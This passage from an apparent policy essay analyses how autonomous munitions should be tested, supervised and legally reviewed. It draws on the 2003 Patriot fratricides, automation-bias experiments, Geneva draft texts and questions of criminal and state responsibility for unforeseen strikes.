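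Another possibility is to allow only certain kinds of learning. A munition might learn to save fuel in strong winds while its target recognition stays fixed. This could be a sensible compromise if engineers can keep the two functions separate. Even then, the sensor might view its targets from angles nobody tested if the munition learns a new flight path.

Britain leaves more room for systems to learn in use. Its directive does not ban such learning, but calls for plans that explain how a team will control it and maintain confidence in the system. When developers intend a system to change, the directive also requires procedures to ensure that it behaves acceptably. Testers still cannot examine a version that does not exist yet.

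Testers could instead test the learning process, by letting the munition learn from many different sets of data and checking the result each time. Each complete run would then count as one trial, so 300 good results would put an upper bound of about 1% on the chance that learning goes wrong. But the data would have to resemble what the munition will encounter in battle, including whatever the enemy does to mislead it. Those conditions are much harder to represent than a mix of parked vehicles. Until testers can represent them convincingly, freezing the target recognition is the safer rule.

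### The draft rule on mission parameters

Under the rolling text of December 2025, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during use, unless a human intervenes.

The text does not define mission parameters, but the most obvious candidates are the limits listed in the neighbouring provision, which cover the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. On that reading, the munition could not extend its two-hour search or add trucks to its list of targets. But it could still learn to identify different objects as air-defence radars, and so attack different objects under the same orders.

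A broader reading would include the target profile and the way the software applies it. That reading fits the reference to machine learning better, because learning in use is more likely to change how a weapon recognises things than its time limit. States that want the broader rule would do better to write it explicitly into the instrument they are due to draft in 2027 and 2028.

The rule was still in the text on 4 September, a few hours before the Group adopted its report. According to that day's United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. Navigation is fairly harmless. Self-protection could mean dodging a missile, but it could also mean firing at whatever appears to threaten the weapon, and then the software would be choosing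 a target.

### How big a change requires a new review?

Developers will also change weapons between missions, and a full legal review after every minor correction would be impractical. States therefore tried to agree on how large a change must be to require another legal review.

The ICRC sets the lowest threshold, requiring a new review for any modification that alters a weapon's function or effects. The December text referred to changes with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By 2 September 2026 the draft used "substantial". Mexico, Belgium and others had concerns about that word. Mozambique thought "material" would be clearer, and Britain proposed "material impact" because lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with it.

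Some delegations wanted to delete the provision or merge it with the one on new weapons. Ukraine considered it an important safeguard, and Peru, Spain and Panama also wanted to keep it. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said the revised draft used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous.

The choice between "substantial" and "material" could matter when a munition is updated. For example, retraining might make a munition attack fewer trucks but more phone masts, while its overall error rate stays the same and only a small part of its software changes. A government could argue that this change is not substantial. It would be harder to deny that it is material, because lawyers generally use that word for something that could affect a decision, and a reviewer who knew about the masts would probably restrict where the army may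 use the munition.

"Material" is therefore the better standard for deciding when to repeat a legal review. But an army can find out whether a change is material only by testing the new version, so it has to test every update, even if it doesn't repeat the legal review. The British directive comes close to requiring this, because developers who update an AI system must test both its new behaviour and the behaviour it had before.

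The retest also has to be large enough. Suppose an update raises the munition's error rate from 0.1% to 1%. In a quick check of 50 encounters, the munition would have about a 60% chance of making no mistakes, so the testers would probably miss the tenfold increase. An army that updates its software every few weeks will be tempted to rely on quick checks like this.

A weapon can also change greatly through a series of updates that are each too minor to require a review. To catch the cumulative change, reviewers should compare each new version with the last one that lawyers approved, not with the one immediately before it.

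A weapon's review can become outdated even if the weapon never changes, for example when the enemy starts to park its radars among phone masts or use a new decoy. The provision debated in Geneva would not require a new review then, because nobody has modified the weapon. Under the British directive, monitoring should reveal that conditions no longer match those of the tests, and an army that learns this should withdraw its approval for that area until testers have tried the munition against the new objects.

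## Can supervision and intervention make up for what was not predicted?

Testers will always miss some of the objects that a munition can mistake for a radar. Under the understanding standard, this need not rule out a launch, because someone can watch the mission and call a munition off before it hits the wrong thing. But the mistaken strike will go ahead unless the supervisor notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, has time to act, and has a working link to the munition.

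### The radar hunt with somebody watching

Suppose an operator watches the munitions over the ten-kilometre square and can veto any attack. An hour into the mission, one munition starts to dive on a mobile phone mast on a trailer.

The software has misidentified the object with high confidence, so the screen shows "air-defence radar", just as it would if the identification were correct. An operator who sees only a symbol has no basis for questioning it. A camera picture or a map of known masts would help, because neither depends on the software's conclusion.

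The operator then has to judge whether the dive is a mistake. A trailer with an antenna might well be a radar. An operator who knows that nobody tested the software near phone masts would be suspicious, but one who has heard only that it is "99% accurate" probably would not. Intervention therefore depends on much the same knowledge the commander needed before launch.

The time available to intervene is also a problem. If the munition chooses its target from 1,500 metres away and dives at 50 metres a second, for example, it arrives in 30 seconds.

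| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 2 |
| The operator notices the dive | 5 |
| The operator studies the picture and checks the map | 12 |
| The operator decides and sends the order | 4 |
| The order arrives and the munition pulls away | 3 |
| **Total** | **26** |

The operator can stop this dive with four seconds to spare. But if a second munition starts to dive less than 17 seconds after the first, the operator will reach it too late. If ten dives begin at random moments over two hours, the chance that at least two begin less than 17 seconds apart is 1 − (1 − 9 × 17/7200)¹⁰, or about 19%. The real chance could be higher, because munitions that share their findings tend to attack together.

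Designers could give the operator another minute by making each munition fly one more circle before it dives, but the radar crew could use that minute to switch off the radar and drive away.

### When the enemy jams the link

Suppose the enemy jams the radio link after an hour. The operator's screen freezes, and a convoy of civilian trucks drives into the square. The outcome depends on the choice Miller wants commanders to make before launch.

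If the munitions keep attacking after they lose contact, nobody is supervising the second hour, and the attack then depends on the commander's original judgement alone. If they stop, the trucks are safe from them, but the enemy can end the attack with a jammer. As a compromise, they could continue only in a part of the square where the commander had already judged it safe to attack without supervision. They would need an accurate position fix to stay within it, though, and an enemy who can jam a radio link may also be able to feed them false satellite-navigation signals.

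If an operator has to approve each attack, jamming the communications link prevents the strike, but if the operator can only veto attacks, jamming removes that safeguard and the strike can still go ahead. A munition that always waits for approval is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, and it is useless to an army that expects to lose contact with it.

Even a fairly dependable supervisor may fail to stop many errors, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the link works during 90% of wrong dives, and the operator has enough time in 80% of those, notices 80% of the ones that remain, and recognises 80% of those as mistakes. The operator then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 46%, of wrong strikes. In the earlier example of 20 objects, this would lower the chance of at least one wrong strike from 18% to about 10%. The commander would reduce the risk about as much by halving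 the number of objects the munitions encounter.

### Two aircraft in 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system provides the best-documented case of supervision failing in war. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

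The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew lacked almost everything that could have warned them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

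The crew's training made matters worse because instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Still, US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

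A minute was not unusually short for this kind of work. Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow a Patriot crew 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a target, after about 20 seconds for detection and before another 20 to prepare the missile.

Commanders responded to the accident by keeping launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the loss of the F-18. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F-18.

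The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. A means of intervention is part of the weapon, and someone who misunderstands it can cause the strike they meant to delay. An Army board later concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, considers that conclusion hindsight.

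### What the crews had learned to trust

The Army had some warning, because a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include information about it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for relying on rote drills instead of judgement. Of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two hit friendly aircraft.

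Trusting the computer might have been reasonable in the war Patriot's designers had in mind, in which missiles would arrive in large numbers. In Iraq, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to one enemy missile.

With that ratio, most alarms can be false even if the software rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the computer recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile. It would raise nine true alarms and about 20 false ones, so an operator who believed every alarm would be wrong more than two times in three. The same problem applies to a munition over a square with three radars and hundreds of trucks. A supervisor needs to know how common the real targets are, as well as how accurate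 the software is.

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, but recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that a person at the controls is enough. In his view, an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The general who asked for his study described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for rare events, and slow to take over when one happens because they have lost track of the situation.

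The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests of upgraded software. Engineers could also find the causes of Patriot's faults, such as overly broad criteria for identifying missiles. An operator who doubts a trained network's choice of target may find no useful explanation for it.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

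Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and said it came from either an AI or a human analyst. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

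People with a little background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from the AI. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short briefing on AI could make them worse supervisors.

But changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

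In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

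The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' result is encouraging for the understanding standard, which depends on people adjusting their trust to the evidence. However, the study can't show that military training made the difference, because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar.

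Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI about 45% of the time. That figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). It therefore seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

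An operator with the power to override a weapon can also make its attacks worse by distrusting it when it is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Neither experiment tested the hardest part of supervision. The participants looked at each aircraft and gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. Someone watching 20 munitions has to notice an error without any prompt, and usually sees the software's answer first. Designers could copy the experiments' order by showing the operator the picture before the label, but the extra decision would take several seconds of a 30-second dive.

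Training cannot make up for a badly designed screen either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study of military decision-making for the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that more human oversight of AI will not by itself prevent misuse. It calls for commanders to understand their AI systems well enough to challenge them.

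### Britain's case for setting limits beforehand

British policy accepts operating parameters set beforehand as a substitute for live supervision. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence argues that live supervision may be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" on performance. It gives the example of a ship that, under attack from hypersonic missiles, may need defences that fire faster than a person can react.

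The arithmetic supports Britain's position here. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. A ship that detects it 30 kilometres away has less than 18 seconds, and the defending weapon needs some of that time to reach the missile. The operator in the radar hunt needed 26 seconds to stop one munition, so a captain who insisted on approving each shot would probably lose the ship.

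*Meaningful Human Command* proposes doing more of the thinking beforehand through an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives that patients write in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. The people responsible would authorise what a weapon may do when events move too fast for them, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. They would first watch the weapon in simulation, with fast engagements slowed down and long patrols speeded up. A commander could review a hundred simulated radar hunts in an afternoon by watching only the moments when the weapon dives.

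That would be good preparation, although it has the same blind spots as any simulation. The medical comparison is imperfect because a commander accepts a risk on behalf of whoever is in the square, whereas a patient who writes a directive accepts a risk to themselves.

The Tornado case is awkward for those who want to rely on parameters, because the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were themselves parameters set in advance. They drew on missiles from all over the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. Limits set in advance can control a weapon only if they suit the place where the commander uses it.

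### The ICRC's case for keeping the power to stop

The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after launch. It therefore wants designers to build autonomous weapons so that users can monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

Choosing a fast weapon does not excuse a commander from this duty, so the ICRC thinks the law may require the commander to use a different weapon that allows intervention. The same reasoning applies when a commander chooses between two autonomous weapons and only one can be stopped. A commander also cannot assume that a self-deactivation device or an advanced fuse satisfies the duty.

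In the radar hunt, suppose the army also has munitions that send a picture and wait for approval. If the radars usually transmit for ten minutes at a time, waiting 26 seconds makes little difference, and the commander would find it hard to justify using the autonomous version near a village. If the crews switch them off after 20 seconds, waiting may lose the target, and the autonomous version would be easier to justify, provided the attack was otherwise lawful.

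The two positions are closer about the ship's gun than they appear. The ICRC's proposed treaty rule would require that users be able to supervise the weapon effectively, and to intervene and deactivate it in time, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. A ship's gun that fires too fast for anyone to veto each shot could meet this rule if the crew can switch it off between attacks.

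Self-neutralisation is a weaker safeguard than deactivation by a person. It ensures that a munition, unlike a mine, does not remain dangerous after its two hours are up, but it cannot stop the munition from attacking a bus in the first hour.

States have also tried to address supervisors' tendency to trust the machine too much. A provisional Geneva text of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A state could meet that wording by giving its operators a one-hour lecture. Requiring tests that include the supervisor would be more useful, because an army would then know how many planted errors its operators stop.

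### What it costs to rely on limits instead

A commander who cannot count on intervention can rely on the limits the ICRC proposes on area, duration, types of target and number of strikes. These limits do not depend on a supervisor staying alert, and a two-hour timer works even when the enemy jams the radio. But each limit also prevents the weapon from striking some enemy radars.

Suppose a radar crew switches on its radar once an hour on average, at unpredictable moments. The chance that it does so at least once is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%, during a two-hour mission, but only 22% during a 15-minute one. The shorter mission exposes fewer passing civilians to the weapon, but it will usually find no active radar.

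**Area.** If the radars could be anywhere in the original square, munitions confined to a square two kilometres on a side will probably miss them. The commander can improve the odds by scouting first, but narrowing the search to the right four square kilometres is much of the work the weapon was meant to do.

The ICRC's restriction of autonomous weapons to purely military objects would prevent their use against trucks that soldiers have taken over. Its rule against using these weapons where civilians are present would also let an enemy protect radars from autonomous attack by moving them into villages.

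A munition that destroys itself when it hits can strike only once, so the number launched limits the number of strikes. This limit is especially valuable when the munitions share software, because it caps the damage if the same error affects all of them. The drawback is that two munitions can destroy at most two radars.

Limits can also restore some human judgement when there is no radio link to the munitions. Instead of launching 20 munitions for two hours, a commander could launch two for 15 minutes, send a drone to see what they hit, and then decide whether to launch the next pair. If the first pair hit a phone mast, the commander can hold back the other 18. The mast is still lost, and the enemy gets more warning and more time to move.

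### When intervention can carry part of the burden

Intervention helps most when the supervisor has information that the weapon lacks. An operator with a camera picture, a current map and a list of objects the weapon wasn't tested on has a fair chance of stopping a dive on a phone mast, but one who sees only the software's symbol will mostly repeat the software's mistakes. Intervention also requires attacks that are slow enough to check and few enough not to overlap, and munitions that stop attacking when they lose contact.

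If the army has tested the operator and the weapon together under these conditions, the commander can reasonably accept somewhat more uncertainty about the software. How much more depends on the share of errors that operators stopped in those tests. A supervisor who stops half of the errors halves the expected number of wrong strikes, but a mission that was far too dangerous without a supervisor would still be too dangerous.

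A commander has to settle almost everything before activating a ship's gun that fires at hypersonic missiles, a large swarm that attacks all at once, or munitions that continue after the enemy has jammed their link. The ship's captain can often do that, because little besides missiles approaches a warship at such speeds, but a commander sending munitions with opaque software over a town usually cannot. When a commander has no usable way to intervene, good grounds for confidence have to come from foresight alone, so the understanding standard requires nearly as much prediction as the prediction standard.

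## Who answers for a strike that nobody foresaw?

Suppose a munition dives on the weather radar at the small airfield, no supervisor stops it, and two civilian technicians die. In 2019 the states meeting in Geneva agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". That leaves the officer who ordered the attack, the officer's superiors, the people who built the weapon, and the state. Different rules apply to each, and an attack can break the law of war even if nobody committed a crime.

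### Ordering an attack and failing to control subordinates

An officer may be criminally liable for ordering an unlawful attack. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers people who commit a war crime themselves, commit it through someone else, or order it.

Under Article 28 of the Statute, a military superior is liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or repress them or report them to investigators. Lawyers call this command responsibility. Suppose a captain keeps launching munitions at airfields to kill their civilian staff, and the captain's colonel never asks about the casualties. The captain is guilty of the attacks, and the colonel may be liable under Article 28.

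Article 28 is attractive for cases involving autonomous weapons because it covers commanders who "should have known" about a crime, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the commander wanted or expected it. If the weapon counted as a subordinate, the officer who launched it could be liable for carelessness.

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) propose treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, much like a soldier, because a commander can give it orders, monitor it, correct it and withdraw it. They write about software that attacks computer networks, but most of their reasoning would also apply to munitions.

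But Article 28 requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, and war crimes require a certain state of mind. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon can be "aware" of the consequences of its actions, but they prefer to argue that the physical act is enough to meet the requirement. They say a commander who failed to prevent a soldier with a mental impairment from killing civilians is still liable, even though the soldier may lack criminal intent.

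That argument is weak for mistaken attacks, because intent separates the crime from an accident. A gunner whose shell drifts onto a weather radar does the same damage as one who aimed at it. If the damage alone counted as a crime, an officer could be liable for a machine's error even though the same error by a soldier would not be a crime.

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that effective control is also doubtful when a weapon acts too fast for anyone to supervise or cannot contact its operators. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and could not communicate with the people who had sent it. They conclude that a commander has no effective control over a weapon that pursues a goal outside its orders. Article 28 does not apply in that case, so their theory works worst for the least predictable weapons.

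Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns against loose use of "commander" and "command responsibility" in policy texts. Superiors must teach their subordinates the law and discipline those who break it, but software cannot understand a legal duty or respond to punishment. Kgomosotho would instead ask whether the operator, programmer or decision-maker is directly liable, which fits the Rome Statute better. The word "commander" is fine for the officer who orders the attack, but it misleads if it implies that the machine committed the crime and the officer only failed to restrain it.

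### What the officer must have known or intended

Direct liability is harder to prove, because carelessness is not enough. Under Additional Protocol I, a person commits the war crime of unlawful attack only if they act "wilfully". The Rome Statute requires them to direct the attack "intentionally", and its Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. Under that article, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 ICC judges interpreted this phrase as virtual certainty, meaning it must be "nigh on impossible" for the person to imagine that the consequence will not follow.

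| The officer's state of mind | "Wilfully" (Additional Protocol I) | Intent and knowledge (Rome Statute) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Is practically certain that the attack will hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Sees a risk to civilians and accepts it | Yes, according to the ICRC's commentary and international tribunals, though scholars still debate this | Probably not |
| Overlooks a risk that a careful officer would have seen | No | No |

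The main dispute is about officers who knowingly take a risk, which common-law countries call recklessness. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that many scholars think Article 30 excludes it. The ICC took that view in its 2012 judgment against Thomas Lubanga. But scholars still debate whether the separate word "intentionally" leaves room for a related civil-law concept, in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts it. National courts may also apply broader definitions. The dispute matters a great deal for autonomous weapons, because an officer who uses one is more likely to be taking a risk than trying to kill civilians.

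The treaties also differ on how much harm a war crime requires. An unlawful attack is a war crime under the Protocol only if it kills or injures civilians. The Rome Statute has no such requirement and expressly covers attacks on civilian objects. If the technicians had been away and no civilians had been hurt, only the Rome Statute could apply, and only if the officer had the necessary intent.

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. An officer who honestly believed the munitions would ignore weather radars did not know they would attack one. The article does not require the belief to be reasonable, though judges may doubt that anyone sincerely held an absurd belief.

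Kgomosotho objects to treating a machine's misidentification as a mistake in this sense, because the law on mistakes concerns human judgement. This objection is right about the machine, but the officer can still be mistaken about what the machine will do.

### The commander knew

Suppose the munition attacked four of the ten weather radars that testers placed in its way. The commander has read the test results and knows there is a weather radar in the square, but still launches an attack in which eight munitions will pass close to it.

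If each of the eight munitions had an independent 40% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. A court could find that the commander was practically certain of a strike on the weather radar, and Bo and colleagues consider practical certainty sufficient under both treaties. But all eight run the same software, so their errors may be correlated, and the chance of at least one attack could be close to 40%. A commander who accepted that risk was reckless, so a conviction would be possible under the Protocol but unlikely at the ICC. Even under the Protocol, prosecutors would have to prove that the commander made the technicians themselves the object of attack, or knew that the harm would be excessive.

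The launch would be unlawful under either standard if no one could stop the munitions, because the commander could have redrawn the square to leave out the airfield. The standards might lead to different results if the commander had told an operator to veto any dive near the airfield. The understanding standard could permit that launch if the operator was likely to stop such dives, but the ICRC's version of the prediction standard would still require the commander to exclude the airfield.

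Neither standard would change the criminal verdict, because breaking a rule of IHL is a war crime only if criminal law makes it one.

It is unclear whether an operator who saw the dive and did nothing would have committed a crime. The negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act, and lawyers still debate whether failing to stop an unlawful attack is equivalent to launching one. The understanding standard relies on people to intervene, but those who fail to might not be criminally liable.

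### The warning went unread

Suppose the same results were on page 40 of a test report that the commander had a day to read but never opened. The commander did not know about the problem, so the attack was neither "wilful" nor intentional. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol expressly excludes ordinary negligence from "wilful" conduct. A commander who avoided reading the report because they suspected what was in it would be closer to recklessness.

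The commander probably broke the duty to take all feasible precautions. Bo and colleagues point out that this is not a war crime in itself, although a court may use it as evidence that the commander meant to attack civilians. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others rely on disciplinary measures. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could apply in some cases.

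Buchan and Tsagourias's theory would make the biggest difference here. They say that commanders should have known about a problem if it appeared in a technical report or if the weapon had misidentified a target in an exercise. If the weapon were legally a subordinate, a commander could be convicted because they had not read the report.

The launch would breach both standards. The commander failed to account for a foreseeable error, and had no good reason to be confident in a weapon they had not read about. Either standard would make the breach easier to prove, because the commander could no longer argue that reading the report had not been feasible. But without a new criminal offence, the commander would still not be guilty of a war crime.

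The answer changes if the commander relied on a summary card and the staff had left the warning off it. Bo and colleagues say users may assume that the people who developed and tested a weapon did so in good faith, since nobody can check everything. The staff, and through them the state, would then be responsible for the failure.

### Nobody could have known

Suppose instead that testers tried the munition against 60 weather radars of many kinds and it attacked none of them. The radar at the airfield had a rare fault that changed its signal, and nobody had reason to suspect this. The commander followed every instruction.

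No one is criminally liable, because criminal intent and knowledge require at least the ability to foresee the harm. The launch would also satisfy the understanding standard, and the prediction standard too if that means accounting for what is reasonably foreseeable. Only a literal reading of the ICRC's phrase "any and all possible strikes" would make the launch unlawful, and even then the commander would lack the state of mind required for a war crime.

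A commander can rely on this excuse only if the problem was unforeseeable. If nobody had tested the munition against weather radars, the commander could have found that out. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in an environment where they have not tested it or cannot reliably predict what it will do.

The excuse also ends once the army knows about the fault. Buchan and Tsagourias would require the commander to have the fault corrected or withdraw the weapon. They would extend this duty to a new commander who learns of an earlier strike, although international courts have so far refused to hold commanders liable for crimes committed before they took over. A new commander who knew about the fault and used the munition again could still be liable for their own attack.

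### The munition learned it in flight

In the last version, the munition had ignored weather radars throughout its tests. It adjusted its target recognition to new signals during the first hour of the mission and attacked the airfield during the second hour.

The commander knew that the munition could learn, but not that it would learn to attack weather radars. This does not meet the Rome Statute's standard of intent or knowledge. If the commander had been warned that munitions of this type had learned similar errors before, a prosecutor might be able to prove recklessness under the Protocol. Buchan and Tsagourias's theory offers little help, because they accept that it may be unreasonable to expect a commander to know what a highly adaptive weapon is about to do.

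Launching the munition may still have been unlawful. Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that people who decide on an attack cannot meet their duty of distinction if they cannot foresee that the weapon will engage only lawful targets. On this view, the commander broke the law by using the weapon, whatever it later hit. According to Bo and colleagues, some states have said they would never deploy weapons that keep learning while in use.

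The prediction standard would prohibit the launch unless the developers had kept the target recognition fixed. The understanding standard would usually prohibit it too, because nobody had tested the changed software, but might allow it if testers had thoroughly examined the learning process or if an operator could reliably stop the munition. Either standard would make the breach clearer but would not turn it into a war crime.

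### The responsibility gap

Scholars call it a responsibility gap when a weapon causes wrongful harm and nobody can be held responsible. In criminal law, there is clearly a gap when nobody could have known about the fault, and there is usually one when the munition learned the error in flight. When the commander failed to read the warning, the answer depends on whether national law punishes carelessness.

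Prosecuting developers would seldom close the responsibility gap. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A manager who hid the results about weather radars to win a contract did not do so to help anyone attack an airfield. It may also be impossible to find out which of many programmers, data labellers and suppliers caused the error.

Pacholska rightly argues that AI did not create the gap, since the law has always excused some honest mistakes, whether they start with a sentry or a computer. But opaque weapons could widen it, because if software fails in ways nobody can anticipate, more commanders will be able to say truthfully that they did not know. Bo and colleagues add that it may be harder to prove what caused the deaths when nobody can reconstruct how the weapon reached its decision.

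### Responsibility without a guilty person

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is guilty. Under rules that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, codified in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A commander's acts are attributable to the state even if the commander exceeded their orders. Intent matters only if the rule that the state broke requires it. A responsible state has to end the breach and make full reparation, and may have to give assurances that it will not happen again.

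In the case of the unread warning, the state is therefore probably responsible for the failure to take precautions, even if no court could convict the commander. It may also be responsible for its own failures, such as not training its officers or, if it is a party to the Protocol, not reviewing the weapon.

Lawyers disagree about whether a strike that nobody could have foreseen is a breach at all. Pacholska imagines a military base with a gun that identifies approaching threats. Villagers carrying machetes run towards the base at night to escape an armed group, and the gun identifies them as attackers. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm this and the commander authorises fire. If the commander took every feasible precaution, Pacholska considers this an honest and reasonable mistake, so the state has not violated the principle of distinction. In the other version, the gun fires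 on its own, which is a breach because someone could have checked. By the same reasoning, the radar hunt would be unlawful whenever the commander could feasibly have had a person confirm each target.

Some legal authorities support the view that honest mistakes are not violations. In 2005 a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but declined to hold Eritrea responsible without evidence that it had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. New Zealand's military manual takes a similar position on targets that a commander honestly believed to be military. Scholars who disagree point out that the Protocol uses "wilfully" only when defining war crimes, which suggests that the ordinary rule against attacking civilians does not require intent. In Geneva, the United States has said that unintended harm from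 a malfunction is not in itself a violation, while Switzerland has said that states remain responsible for unlawful harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions.

A new standard could make more difference to state responsibility than to a criminal trial. If a treaty prohibited launching a weapon without adequate prediction or understanding, such a launch would breach the treaty whether or not the principle of distinction requires intent. The state would still not be responsible if its commander had met the standard.

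To cover those strikes as well, states would have to accept liability without fault, as they already have for objects they launch into space. At present, armies often pay victims as a goodwill gesture, whether or not the attack was lawful. The United States paid victims after its 2015 air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which, as Pacholska notes, many consider an obvious violation.

Pacholska worries that making the state's responsibility depend on the commander's breach could be unfair to the commander. A complex weapon might pass its legal review, malfunction in conditions like those of its tests, and leave an officer facing military justice. Pacholska therefore suggests that a weapon able to change its own rules could count as an agent of the state, so its conduct would be attributed directly to the state. No state or court has tried this. Attribution alone would also not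 make the state responsible, because there must still be a breach. If honest mistakes do not violate the principle of distinction, a court would have to ask whether the machine's mistake was honest, which makes little sense.

### Does the understanding standard reward ignorance?

One objection to the understanding standard is that it gives commanders a reason to know less. An officer who reads the report about the weather radars and launches anyway may face prosecution for a war crime, while one who doesn't read it probably will not.

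The problem is real, but it comes from the mental elements of existing criminal law and would remain under a prediction standard. The understanding standard discourages ignorance because commanders must meet it before launching. A commander who has not read the test report has no good grounds for confidence and may not launch.

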